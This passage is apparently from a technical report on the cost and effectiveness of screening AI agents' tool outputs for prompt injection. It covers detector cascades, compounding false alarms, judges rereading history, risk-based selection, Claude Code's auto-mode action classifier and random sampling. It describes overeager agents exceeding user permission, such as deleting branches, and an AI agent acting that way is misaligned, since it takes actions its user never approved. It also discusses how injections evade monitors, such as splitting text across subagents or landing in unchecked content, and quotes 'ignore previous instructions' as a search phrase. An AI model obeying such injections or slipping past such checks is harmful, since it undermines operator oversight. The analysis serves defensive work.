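Compared with GPT-4o alone, SCOUT took 40% less time and missed 46% fewer attacks (16 instead of 30), but the share of harmless texts it passed was 5.1 percentage points lower. The two simpler cascades missed 23 and 20 attacks, so at least half of the improvement comes from combining several detectors with a judge, and the rest comes from choosing them for each text. SCOUT missed only four fewer attacks than the better of the simpler cascades.

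The false positive rate rose from 2.1% to 7.2%. This matters for an agent that makes many tool calls, because a run with 40 calls would have about three false alarms instead of one. Many of the harmless texts in this test contain legitimate instructions, so the rate on ordinary tool outputs could be lower.

SCOUT runs its 4-billion-parameter predictor on every text, so the predictor has to save more time than it takes. The condition is

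(1 − *e*) × (judge time − small detectors' time) > predictor time

SCOUT escalated 57% of texts to GPT-4o, which took 1.457 seconds per text. The small detectors handled the other 43% in about 0.062 seconds each. Compared with sending every text to GPT-4o, this saved an average of 0.60 seconds per text (0.43 × (1.457 − 0.062)), not counting the predictor's reported time of 0.025 seconds on an A100.

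That figure is the time a server takes to process many texts together, divided by the number of texts. The predictor writes about 110 tokens per detector, and an A100 needs at least 4 milliseconds per token if the predictor is stored at two bytes per parameter. A single agent would therefore wait at least 0.44 seconds for the prediction. SCOUT would still be faster than GPT-4o alone, but by about 11% instead of 40%.

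On a busy judge server, the cascade can save more time than this, because fewer calls also shorten the queue. If the judge would otherwise be busy 90% of the time, sending it only 57% of the texts reduces this to 51%. By the queueing formula used earlier, the average wait then falls by a factor of almost nine. Any cascade with the same escalation rate has this advantage.

SCOUT's results on three other benchmarks were mixed. With GPT-4o as the judge, it screened 1,000 texts from BIPIA in 309 seconds and missed 2.6% of attacks, compared with 1,654 seconds and 4.4% for GPT-4o alone. On IHEval, which tests conflicts between instructions from different sources, it took about a third of the time but missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o alone. Most of the small detectors performed close to chance on IHEval, so choosing among them couldn't help much.

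A single fine-tuned model was less reliable on new data. The same 4-billion-parameter model, trained directly to detect attacks, correctly classified 97.3% of SCOUT's own test set, more than SCOUT did, but it caught only 25% to 47% of attacks on the three other benchmarks. An operator whose tool outputs vary a lot could therefore start with several small detectors and a judge to decide close votes. The predictor is worth adding only if the operator's own labeled examples show that different detectors are reliable on different kinds of text.

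## How screening costs build up over an agent's run

A cascade lowers the average cost of one check, but an agent incurs that cost at every tool call. Most of the total is the average cost per check multiplied by the number of calls. The effects of occasional slow checks, false alarms, and judges that reread the agent's history are harder to add up, and they get worse as runs get longer.

### The example agent's bill

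The table covers the example agent's 40 tool calls and 120 seconds of model time. It assumes the agent waits for each screening verdict before taking its next step.

| | Encoder, 20 ms | Encoder, 100 ms | Judge, 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added latency per run | 0.8 s | 4 s | 60 s |
| Share of model time | 0.7% | 3.3% | 50% |
| Price per check | $0.00006 | $0.00006 | $0.0007 |
| Price per run | $0.0025 | $0.0025 | $0.028 |
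| Added latency, a million runs | 222 hours | 1,111 hours | 16,667 hours |
| Price, a million runs | $2,500 | $2,500 | $28,000 |

Both detectors are cheap compared with the main model. Zhu and colleagues found a median cost of $0.07 per step for coding agents. At that rate, 40 steps cost $2.80, so the encoder adds about 0.1% and the judge 1%. The judge's delay is a bigger problem, because a two-minute task now takes three minutes. Running the checks while the model plans can hide most of that delay, but it doesn't reduce the price or the number of false alarms.

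The judge column combines figures from two judges. The price comes from Liang and colleagues, whose ordinary judge cost $0.00068 to $0.00083 per check on benchmark attacks. Those attacks differ in length from the example agent's tool outputs. That judge also took 3.7 to 5.0 seconds per check, so 40 checks would add 148 to 200 seconds, more than the model time. The column's 1.5 seconds is roughly what Le and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on chatbot prompts.

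The encoder's price is what Groq charges for the hosted 22M version of Prompt Guard 2. A network trip would probably push a hosted check well above 20 milliseconds. The range also depends on the operator scanning an output's four windows together. Scanning them one after another, at the 92.4 milliseconds per window that Meta reports for the 86M version, would add 14.8 seconds per run.

Estimates of the total delay that screening adds to a run should use the mean time per check rather than the median, because the total includes the slow checks. At *Reflex-Guard*'s mean of 53 milliseconds, 40 checks would add 2.1 seconds, but using its median of 41 milliseconds would give an estimate of 1.6 seconds.

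### Slow checks become likely

If slow checks occur independently, the chance that at least one of 40 takes longer than the p99 is

1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

By the same formula, 87% of runs contain at least one check slower than the p95, and 4% contain at least one slower than the p99.9. In half the runs, the slowest check takes longer than about the p98 of single checks. If an operator promises that 99% of runs will contain no check longer than one second, only about one check in 4,000 can exceed that limit.

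One slow check hardly matters when the encoder is fast. *Reflex-Guard*'s p99 latency of 326 milliseconds would be unnoticeable in a two-minute run. A slow check does more harm when it takes tens of seconds, or when the application ends the run after a missed deadline.

In practice, slow checks tend to cluster, because heavy traffic slows every check that arrives in the same period. Fewer than 33% of runs therefore contain a slow check, but the affected runs may contain many. At the speeds Liang and colleagues measured for CAITLYN, 40 checks would take about 90 seconds under lighter load and about 207 seconds under heavier load.

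### False alarms compound

The formula also applies to false alarms. If a detector has a false-positive rate of *f* and makes independent errors, the share of harmless runs that it flags at least once in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| FPR per check | 10 calls | 40 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would interrupt a third of the example agent's harmless runs, even though that rate is good compared with those of most published detectors.

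In practice, errors cluster because detectors misclassify particular kinds of text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorts a detector's false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious. Technical instructions made up 30% of them, and discussions of security or software platforms made up 26%. Another 20% contained trigger words with more than one meaning. An agent that reads server documentation will usually encounter far more of this kind of text than one that reads invoices.

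Suppose the average false positive rate is 1%, but all the false alarms come from a tenth of runs, where the rate is 10%. The detector then flags only about 10% of runs instead of 33%. Each of those runs has four false alarms on average, so the agent may be unable to finish the task even if the application lets it retry.

Liu's replays of clean tool outputs allow a rough test of the independence assumption. AgentDojo's tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. The original Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of these outputs, so with independent errors it would have flagged at least one output in 74% of tasks, but it did so in only 54%. For ProtectAI v2, the formula predicts 71%, and the measured rate was 69%. Some of the gap for Prompt Guard arises because the formula uses the average task length, which gives too high a result when lengths vary. The independence estimate is a reasonable warning, but probably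 too pessimistic for some detectors. These tasks are also much shorter than 40 calls, and errors have more opportunity to cluster in a long run on one subject.

Published false-positive rates may be per check or per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a harmless run as a false positive if the guard intervenes at any step. Over 40 independent checks, a run-level rate of 5% corresponds to only 0.13% per check. A reader who compared the 5% directly with a detector's 1% per check would wrongly conclude that the detector had the lower false-positive rate.

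To flag no more than 1% of harmless 40-call runs, a detector needs a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.025% per check. Small tests can't confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, it would flag 30% of harmless 40-call runs. An operator would need to test around 12,000 harmless outputs without any flags to be reasonably confident that the FPR is below 0.025%.

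The average number of false alarms doesn't depend on clustering. At an FPR of 1%, the average is 0.4 per run. If each one triggers a 3-second retry, false alarms add 1.2 seconds to the average run. If a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, a million runs need about 3,300 hours of review, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person.

Reducing false alarms can help an agent finish more tasks even if the detector's overall accuracy barely changes. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that reviews each action before the agent takes it. One version of its training gives extra weight to safe or unsafe actions, depending on which the guard currently handles worse. In a test on recorded actions, this raised accuracy on safe actions from 75.3% to 78.4%, while overall accuracy rose by less than one point. With the guard trained this way, an agent's score for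 completing harmless AgentDojo tasks rose from 85.3 to 90.7, and the attack success rate rose by 0.3 percentage points.

### Rereading the history

So far, each check has covered only the newest tool output. A judge can also read everything the agent has seen up to that point, which helps when an attacker spreads an injection over several pages. But then the judge reads the first output 40 times, the second 39 times, and so on.

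If each step adds *t* tokens, the judge reads *k* × *t* tokens at step *k*. Over *n* steps the total is

*t* + 2*t* + 3*t* + … + *nt* = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) uses the same derivation for the agent's main model, which also receives its history again at every step. Because the total contains *n*², doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the total. A judge that reads only the newest output processes *n* × *t* tokens. Rereading the history multiplies that by (*n* + 1) / 2, or 20.5 for a run of 40 steps.

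| 40 steps of 2,048 tokens | Newest output only | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the last check | 2,048 | 81,920 |
| Tokens per run | 81,920 | 1,679,360 |
| Input price per run, Haiku 5.5 | $0.008 | $0.17 |
| Input price per run, GPT-6 Astra | $0.82 | $16.79 |
| Minimum reading time per run, 8B judge on an A100 | 4.2 s | 86 s |

The last full-history check covers as many tokens as all 40 checks of new outputs combined. The table leaves out the judge's instructions, its answers and anything the agent writes. The reading times leave out the computation for attention, which also grows with the length of the text.

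Prompt caching reduces the cost because each prompt mostly repeats the one before. At Haiku 5.5's cache prices, input for the whole run would cost $0.026 instead of $0.17. That is still about three times the cost of reading only new outputs, and over 80 steps it would be five times. *Beyond Context Limits* (2025) points out that providers usually charge for cached tokens even though they don't process them again, so the total still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Operators who run the judge on their own GPUs can keep the earlier results in memory and avoid most of the repeated reading.

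A fixed limit on what the judge reads prevents this growth. If the judge sees at most the last four outputs, it reads about 315,000 tokens per run, less than a fifth of the full-history total. It can still catch an injection split between neighboring outputs, but not one split between the 5th and 30th outputs.

The application can also keep a compact record of earlier steps. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) tests this on an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. On the larger of two tasks, the agent used 627,000 tokens with a compact record and 1.25 million when it received its whole message history each time. A compact record is riskier for a judge, because the record may omit the sentence that contains the injection.

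### What ScopeJudge showed its judges

More history is worth including only if it improves the verdicts. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured this for judges that review an agent's tool calls before they run. The agents were doing penetration testing, or trying to break into a client's systems with permission. Each user's request set limits, such as a server the agent must not touch, and the judge had to reject any call that crossed them.

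Five professional penetration testers labeled all 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs. The median run had 38.5 calls, close to the example agent's 40. The tasks were set up so that the easiest solution broke the rules, and 7.7% of the calls broke them. Caldwell and colleagues then gave eight judges five views of each call and calculated costs from exact token counts and list prices. The table shows the results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with the highest F1 of the eight judges.

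| What the judge sees | Tool output in view | Cost per 1,000 calls | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules and the proposed call | none | $0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| The above and the user's request | none | $1.38 | 79% | 40% |
| The above and earlier tool calls | none | $3.22 | 87% | 50% |
| The above and summaries of tool outputs | summarized | $4.81 | 86% | 51% |
| The full transcript, with the agent's reasoning | word for word | $6.01 | 86% | 53% |

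When given general rules but not the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught almost none of the violations, because a network scan alone doesn't show whether the client allowed it. Adding the request raised recall to between 60% and 94%, depending on the judge, and the cost per call stayed roughly constant throughout a run.

Adding the earlier calls helped GLM-5.2. Adding the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning nearly doubled the cost again, but raised precision by three points and didn't improve recall. For the four proprietary judges, recall was highest when they received only the rules, the request and the proposed call. With the full transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 81% to 44%, while its cost rose from $2.03 to $8.07 per 1,000 calls. Claude Opus 4.8's recall fell from 94% to 84%, and its cost rose from $4.20 to $17.64. A long history might make a forbidden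 call look like a natural next step, though the study doesn't test this. Both models' precision improved with the full transcript, so they also raised fewer false alarms.

The full transcript cost about four times as much as the request-only view for GLM-5.2, Sonnet and Opus. This is far less than the factor of 20.5 above because every check also includes fixed instructions, the proposed call and the judge's own output. Summaries don't reliably save money, because the judge model has to write them first. With Qwen3.6-35B, another open-weight judge, the view with summaries cost $2.58 per 1,000 calls, compared with $1.77 for the full transcript.

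The views also differ in how much text an attacker can put in front of the judge. With the full transcript, an injection in a web page reaches the judge word for word. A summary may remove the injection, but the model that writes the summary has to read it. The three cheapest views contain no tool output, but the agent may copy an attacker's text into a call, for example in a web address or shell command. Showing earlier calls gives the attacker more places for such text.

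Nobody attacked the judges in this study, so Caldwell and colleagues describe its results as an upper bound on what the longer views can safely achieve. They ran each combination only once, so small differences in the table may be noise. The agents committed the violations on their own, without any injections. A judge that compares each call with the user's request could still stop some injected actions, such as an email the user never asked for, without reading the page that caused it.

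False alarms are a severe problem here. When given the earlier calls as context, GLM-5.2 flagged 13.3% of all calls, and half of those flags were wrong, which gives a false-positive rate of about 7%. If errors were independent, about 95% of harmless 40-call runs would have at least one rejected call. These tasks were designed to tempt an agent, so ordinary tasks should produce fewer false alarms. Even the human experts often disagreed, with an average F1 of 0.78 when measured against the majority of their colleagues, compared with 0.66 for GLM-5.2 at its best.

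### One check at the end of a run

An operator can avoid repeated reading by checking once, when the agent finishes. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of such a check in *MCAIR*, although their judges were looking for false reports of task completion rather than prompt injection. Each judge saw the task, the relevant files and one of three amounts of evidence, across 1,956 runs. The F1 scores below are averages for runs by three agent models.

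| Evidence | GPT-4o-mini: tokens | Time | F1 | DeepSeek-V3.2: tokens | Time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1,160 | 1.46 s | 0.68 | 1,160 | 0.97 s | 0.65 |
| Final answer and last 30% of the run | 2,700 | 1.61 s | 0.68 | 2,930 | 1.73 s | 0.73 |
| Final answer and full run | 4,960 | 2.13 s | 0.67 | 5,540 | 3.11 s | 0.73 |

Judging the full run instead of the final answer took 4.3 times as many tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8 times as many for DeepSeek. The time rose less, by factors of 1.5 and 3.2. Neither judge did better with the full run than with its last 30%, which needed about half as many tokens. Xu and colleagues suspect that the earlier steps mostly distracted the judges with tool errors and drafts. Skipping the first 70% of a run would be a bad idea when screening for injections, because an attacker can place one in the first page the agent opens.

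These figures are for one check per run. If a run had seven equal steps and DeepSeek reread the growing history after each one, it would process about 26,000 tokens instead of 5,540. A single check at the end avoids this rereading but comes too late to prevent anything.

MCAIR's own detector is an activation probe, so it can run at every step without rereading the history. Scoring took less than 0.2 milliseconds per step, or under 8 milliseconds for 40 steps, not counting the time to copy the hidden states from the GPU. The probe's F1 averaged 0.79, higher than either judge's, but Xu and colleagues did not train it to find injections.

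### Parallel tool calls

Many agents can request several tool calls in one step. If the example agent makes its 40 calls in ten steps of four, the application can check the four outputs from each step at the same time. A 1.5-second judge then adds 15 seconds instead of 60. The price stays at $0.028 because the judge still processes every output. If each step still takes 3 seconds, model time also falls from 120 seconds to 30, so the judge still adds 50% to model time.

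The agent must wait for the slowest of the four checks. In half of the steps, that check takes longer than about 84% of single checks, so the actual delay will be somewhat more than 15 seconds.

An encoder can process the four outputs as one batch. They contain 8,192 tokens, or 32 windows of 256 tokens, which took 42 milliseconds on Addagada's card. Ten such batches take 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.74 seconds for 40 separate checks. Parallel calls help a full-history judge even more if it reads the history once per step and judges all four new outputs together. It then processes 450,560 tokens per run instead of 1,679,360. However, an injection in one output could sway all four verdicts.

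The number of false alarms doesn't change if the application still checks each output separately. But the application can withhold only the flagged output and let the agent continue with the other three, which is less disruptive than stopping the step.

### Subagents

The main agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate agent that starts with a short description of its job instead of the full history. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) explains that this avoids much of the quadratic growth in a single agent's token use, because each subagent rereads only a short history. A judge that reads the history also avoids much of this growth. If four subagents make ten calls each, their judges process 4 × 2,048 × 55 = 450,560 tokens, the same as with parallel calls.

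The subagents also send reports to the main agent. The operator should check these too, because a subagent that has read an injection may repeat it. Four reports bring the number of checks to 44, and at an FPR of 1% the share of harmless runs with a false alarm rises from 33% to 36%. If the subagents run at the same time, the judge adds about 15 seconds for their tool outputs and another 1.5 seconds for the reports.

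Some designs keep the main agent's history even shorter. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), each subagent responds once to a short task description, and the main agent keeps only a brief record of each completed step. A judge that reads this record has little text to process, but the record contains only what other models wrote down. The application therefore has to screen the original tool outputs where the subagents receive them.

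Dividing the history also hides some attacks. If two subagents each read half of an injection, neither one's judge sees both halves. The halves may come together only in the main agent's context, after each has passed its own check. One more check, in which a judge reads all the reports together, could catch the attack, but only if both halves are still in the reports.

Delegation doesn't always make a run cheaper. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, agents that could delegate used far fewer tokens than a single agent on long crafting tasks. On two other benchmarks they used many more, because they had learned longer strategies while the single agent stopped early. If those strategies involve more tool calls, screening costs rise too. An operator who adds subagents should therefore count checks per completed task, including checks on the subagents' reports, before assuming that shorter histories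 will save money.

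## Screening only some content: selection by risk and random sampling

The totals so far assume that the application checks every tool output. An operator can run fewer checks by using selection or sampling. Selection skips content or actions that carry little risk, such as the output of a calculator, and leaves them with no protection. Sampling checks a random share of everything, such as one output in twenty, so every output has the same small chance of being checked.

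### When a check pays

A check is worth running if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the text contains an attack, *r* is the detector's recall, and *L* is the average loss that catching an attack prevents. The cost of the check is *c*, the false-positive rate is *f*, and the cost of a false alarm is *F*. Since *p* is nearly always small, 1 − *p* is close to 1.

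The table applies the rule to two agents. One ranks résumés for a company, and an injection the detector misses wastes half an hour of a recruiter's time. The other reads public web pages and can only write summaries, so an injection can spoil a summary but do little else. Both use a Haiku 5.5 judge that writes a 200-token answer. A false alarm takes the recruiter 30 seconds to review, at $30 an hour, and wastes one step for the web agent. The losses and the judge's accuracy are assumptions.

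| | Résumé agent | Web-summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack probability | 0.1% | 0.0008% |
| Loss prevented per caught attack | $15 | $1 |
| Expected benefit per check, at 70% recall | $0.0105 | $0.0000056 |
| Price of the check | $0.0003 | $0.0003 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $0.25 | $0.07 |
| Expected false-alarm cost, at a 1% FPR | $0.0025 | $0.0007 |
| Total cost per check | $0.0028 | $0.0010 |

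The résumé check saves nearly four times what it costs, while the web check costs about 180 times what it saves. A cheaper detector wouldn't make the web check worthwhile, because the false alarms alone cost over 100 times the expected benefit.

The cost *c* should include the time anyone spends waiting for the check. At $30 an hour, a 1.5-second wait costs $0.0125, about 40 times the judge's price. If a recruiter had to wait for the check on every résumé, the check would no longer be worth its cost.

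The agent's capabilities matter at least as much as the price of screening. The web check would break even if each caught attack prevented a loss of about $180. An agent that can also send email or spend money could lose far more than that, but *L* is an average over all attacks, including those the agent would have ignored. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 5,200 trials measuring how often 13 models obeyed injections in web pages. The rate peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. If an agent obeys 1% of the injections it reads, each successful one would have to cause a loss of about $18,000 for the check to break even. A skilled attacker who targets a particular agent should succeed much more often than 1% of the time.

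### How often attacks occur

The attack probability is the least certain number in the rule. For the web, the table uses Khodayari and colleagues' count of 9,676 pages with injections among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. They searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and then validated the matches. They missed injections that used other phrases, so in that respect the figure is a lower bound.

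For most agents, though, it also overstates the danger. Site operators wrote about 81% of these injections, and many of the prompts in the wider study were meant to protect content or expose bots. Only 127 pages, about one in 9 million, had an injection in something a user had posted, such as a forum comment. The injections were also concentrated on 285 of the 24.8 million sites, so the risk depends heavily on which sites an agent visits.

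Google searched the same public archive of web pages and found that the prompt injections were mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and simple experiments, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, so neither study covers the places where strangers post the most text.

Résumés are a much more hostile source. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to influence the software in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. Over 90% of it contained no instructions, only data such as invisible lists of skills. This report doesn't count such data as prompt injection, and a detector trained to find instructions would probably miss it. Fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained an injected instruction, so the 0.1% in the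 table is a high estimate. Screening is still worthwhile if at least about one résumé in 3,750 contains one.

Estimates differ widely even for the same kind of content. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports that the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of résumés, while the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates 1%. The trend is also unclear. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports a sevenfold rise in the résumé study's numbers between July 2024 and November 2025. But Zhang, Jiang and colleagues write that the share of such résumés fell slightly in the latest year while their number grew. Much of the sevenfold rise may therefore reflect a larger volume of résumés rather than a larger share, and the rule depends on the share.

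Incident reports don't show how common prompt injection attacks are. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says few attacks reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare.

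These estimates run from one in 9 million to nearly one in 1,000. An operator can still use the rule by turning it around and asking how common attacks would have to be:

*p* > (*c* + *f* × *F*) / (*r* × *L*)

This leaves out a term that is negligible when *p* is small. For a web agent with the costs in the table and a loss of $1,000 per attack, the break-even rate is 1.4 per million. An operator who knows only that the rate is between 10 and 1,000 per million can decide to run the check.

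### Choosing what to skip

If a share *q* of all attacks arrives in the content that an operator checks, and the detector's recall is *r*, overall recall is *q* × *r*. Suppose an operator skips half of an agent's tool outputs, and that half contains only 2% of attacks. A detector with 70% recall then catches 68.6% of all attacks at half the cost.

The 2% holds only while attackers can't easily get their text into the skipped half. A rule such as "skip short texts" fails when an attacker writes a short injection. It is safer to select by facts that an attacker can't change, such as which tool produced a text. BrowseSafe does this by flagging tools that return untrusted content. But a tool that sounds trustworthy can also return untrusted text. For example, sellers may write the product names in a shop's own database, and Liu planted injections in product names for τ-bench.

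An operator can also choose what to screen based on the action the agent is about to take. An action that can't cause lasting harm has a small *L*, so checking it is rarely worthwhile, whatever the agent has read. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of this approach.

### How auto mode decides what to check

Claude Code originally required its user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, this action classifier checks whether the user authorized an action. It uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool outputs or the agent's own prose. It isn't a prompt injection detector; a separate probe adds warnings to suspicious tool outputs.

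So there are two kinds of check, and selection applies only to the more expensive one. The probe scans what comes back from file reads, web fetches, shell commands and outside tools. The classifier reviews only actions that get past two exemptions:

1. Tools on a fixed allowlist run without review because they can't change anything. They include file reads, text searches and code navigation. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
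2. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web fetches, outside tools, new subagents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

The classifier reviews web fetches even though they only read, which makes sense because a web address can carry stolen data out. The second exemption is less clearly safe, since an injection could make the agent write a harmful script inside the project. If the agent then runs the script, the classifier checks what the script does. If the user runs it by hand, the classifier doesn't check it, and the only protection is the user's own review of the changes. The exemptions have also gained exceptions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier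 even inside the project, and the agent's first read outside the project prompts the user.

Anthropic doesn't give the share of actions that skip the classifier, so the saving from selection is unknown. The saving must vary a lot between an agent that mostly edits code and one that mostly runs commands.

### The two stages of the action classifier

The classifier first outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. The same model runs again, this time with written reasoning, only if the first answer is to block. The second prompt differs from the first only in its final instruction, so nearly all of it is already in the prompt cache.

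At Haiku 5.5 prices, running the second stage on a 10,000-token transcript with 200 tokens of reasoning would cost $0.0011 without the cache and $0.0002 with it. Actual prices are higher because Anthropic runs the classifier on a larger model, Sonnet 5 by default. The first stage mostly saves time. At 19 milliseconds per token, running the second stage on only 8.5% of harmless actions cuts their average wait for reasoning from 3.8 seconds to 0.3 seconds.

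Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. None of these cases measures how well auto mode detects injections, though the data-theft cases are the closest to what an injected agent might do. Anthropic gives no recall or false-positive rate for the probe.

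The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it comes from nine misses in only 52 overeager cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The data-theft set is much larger, and misses roughly tripled there too, so the second stage almost certainly lets more dangerous actions through.

It's still easy to see why Anthropic accepted this. If 20 of the example agent's 40 calls reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the first stage alone would wrongly block at least one action in 83% of harmless runs, while the two stages together would do so in 8%.

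The rule for when a check is worth its cost also applies to the second stage. The second stage prevents 8.1 false blocks per 100 harmless actions but lets through about ten more of every 100 overeager ones. Suppose a false block costs one $0.07 step, one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and the second stage's own small cost is ignored. The second stage is then worthwhile as long as a missed action costs less than about $545 on average. A deleted production database costs far more than that. But $0.07 also understates the cost of a false block, because auto mode pauses and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

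In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For example, it might have treated an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

Because the classifier never sees tool outputs, an injected file can't sway it, and it can still block the agent from uploading passwords when the user didn't ask it to. But it can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Some of Caldwell and colleagues' judges similarly did worse with full transcripts.

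### Auto mode as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, with a few exceptions, such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data.

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on token use, cost and latency. Since August 7, 2026, Anthropic has paid for the classifier's tokens on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. For business and cloud accounts, Anthropic counts the classifier's tokens toward usage if Claude Code has to send the classifier a separate request. If Anthropic's server reviews the action as part of the agent's ordinary model request, there is no separate call to bill. *Claude Code Auto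 Mode*, a set of user notes, dates the switch to server review for these accounts to September 19. Although someone still pays for the computation, *c* is now only the delay for most users.

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person review everything it let through would have caught only those 6.

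The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at stake. Real users aren't very attentive either. They approve 97% of permission requests, though most requests are probably harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject 39% of plans. The testers also got worse with practice, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length. This favors selection when the reviewer is a person, because every unnecessary request makes the next check less reliable.

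Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because the latest Claude models were fooled only 0.09% of the time without any safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

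In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. But 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. One worry was a software package whose setup instructions look routine but make the agent install a second, malicious package. It's hard to see how a classifier would recognize that, since the user did want the software set up. When auto mode first came out, Willison had objected that AI-based protections are not deterministic.

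Later in August, Willison (2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison and Rehberger recommend running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys. A sandbox lowers *L* in the rule for every attack, including those that no detector recognizes.

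### What a random sample can catch

Sampling requires no judgment about which content is risky. If the application checks a random share *s* of all outputs with a detector of recall *r*, it catches any one attack with probability

*s* × *r*

because the sample has to include the attack and the detector has to recognize it. At a sampling rate of 5% and a recall of 70%, that is 3.5%. The other 96.5% of attacks reach the agent with no flag.

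Over many attempts the odds improve. If an attacker makes *k* attempts, and the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *s* × *r*)^*k*

With the same detector and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.965^100, or 97%.

| Sampling rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| 10% | 7% | 52% | 99.9% |
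| 100% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a 5% sampling rate, the first catch comes on average at the 29th attempt, after 28 attacks have gone through undetected. If the check runs on logs after the agent has acted, the 29th has gone through as well. Sampling logs doesn't itself block attacks, but it finds them, measures how common they are, and can alert the operator, who can then block the source before the rest of the campaign arrives.

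The 97% is also optimistic, because attackers often reuse the same text. An encoder that misses an injection once will miss every identical copy. If all *k* attempts are identical, the chance of noticing the campaign is

*r* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

For 100 attempts at a 5% rate, that is 70%, and further attempts cannot raise it above the detector's recall. Real campaigns probably fall between the two formulas. An operator who samples could spend some of the savings on a stronger or second detector, since higher recall would raise that limit, unlike a higher sampling rate.

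Flagging an attack is useful only if someone then recognizes it as one. Suppose an operator's agents process a million outputs a day, and 100 of them belong to a campaign. A 5% sample contains 50,000 outputs. With an FPR of 1%, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and catches three or four real attacks. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need over four hours a day to review them. Google had the same problem in its search of the web, where most of the simple matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection. It used Gemini to filter them out before people reviewed the rest.

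### Measuring the attack rate

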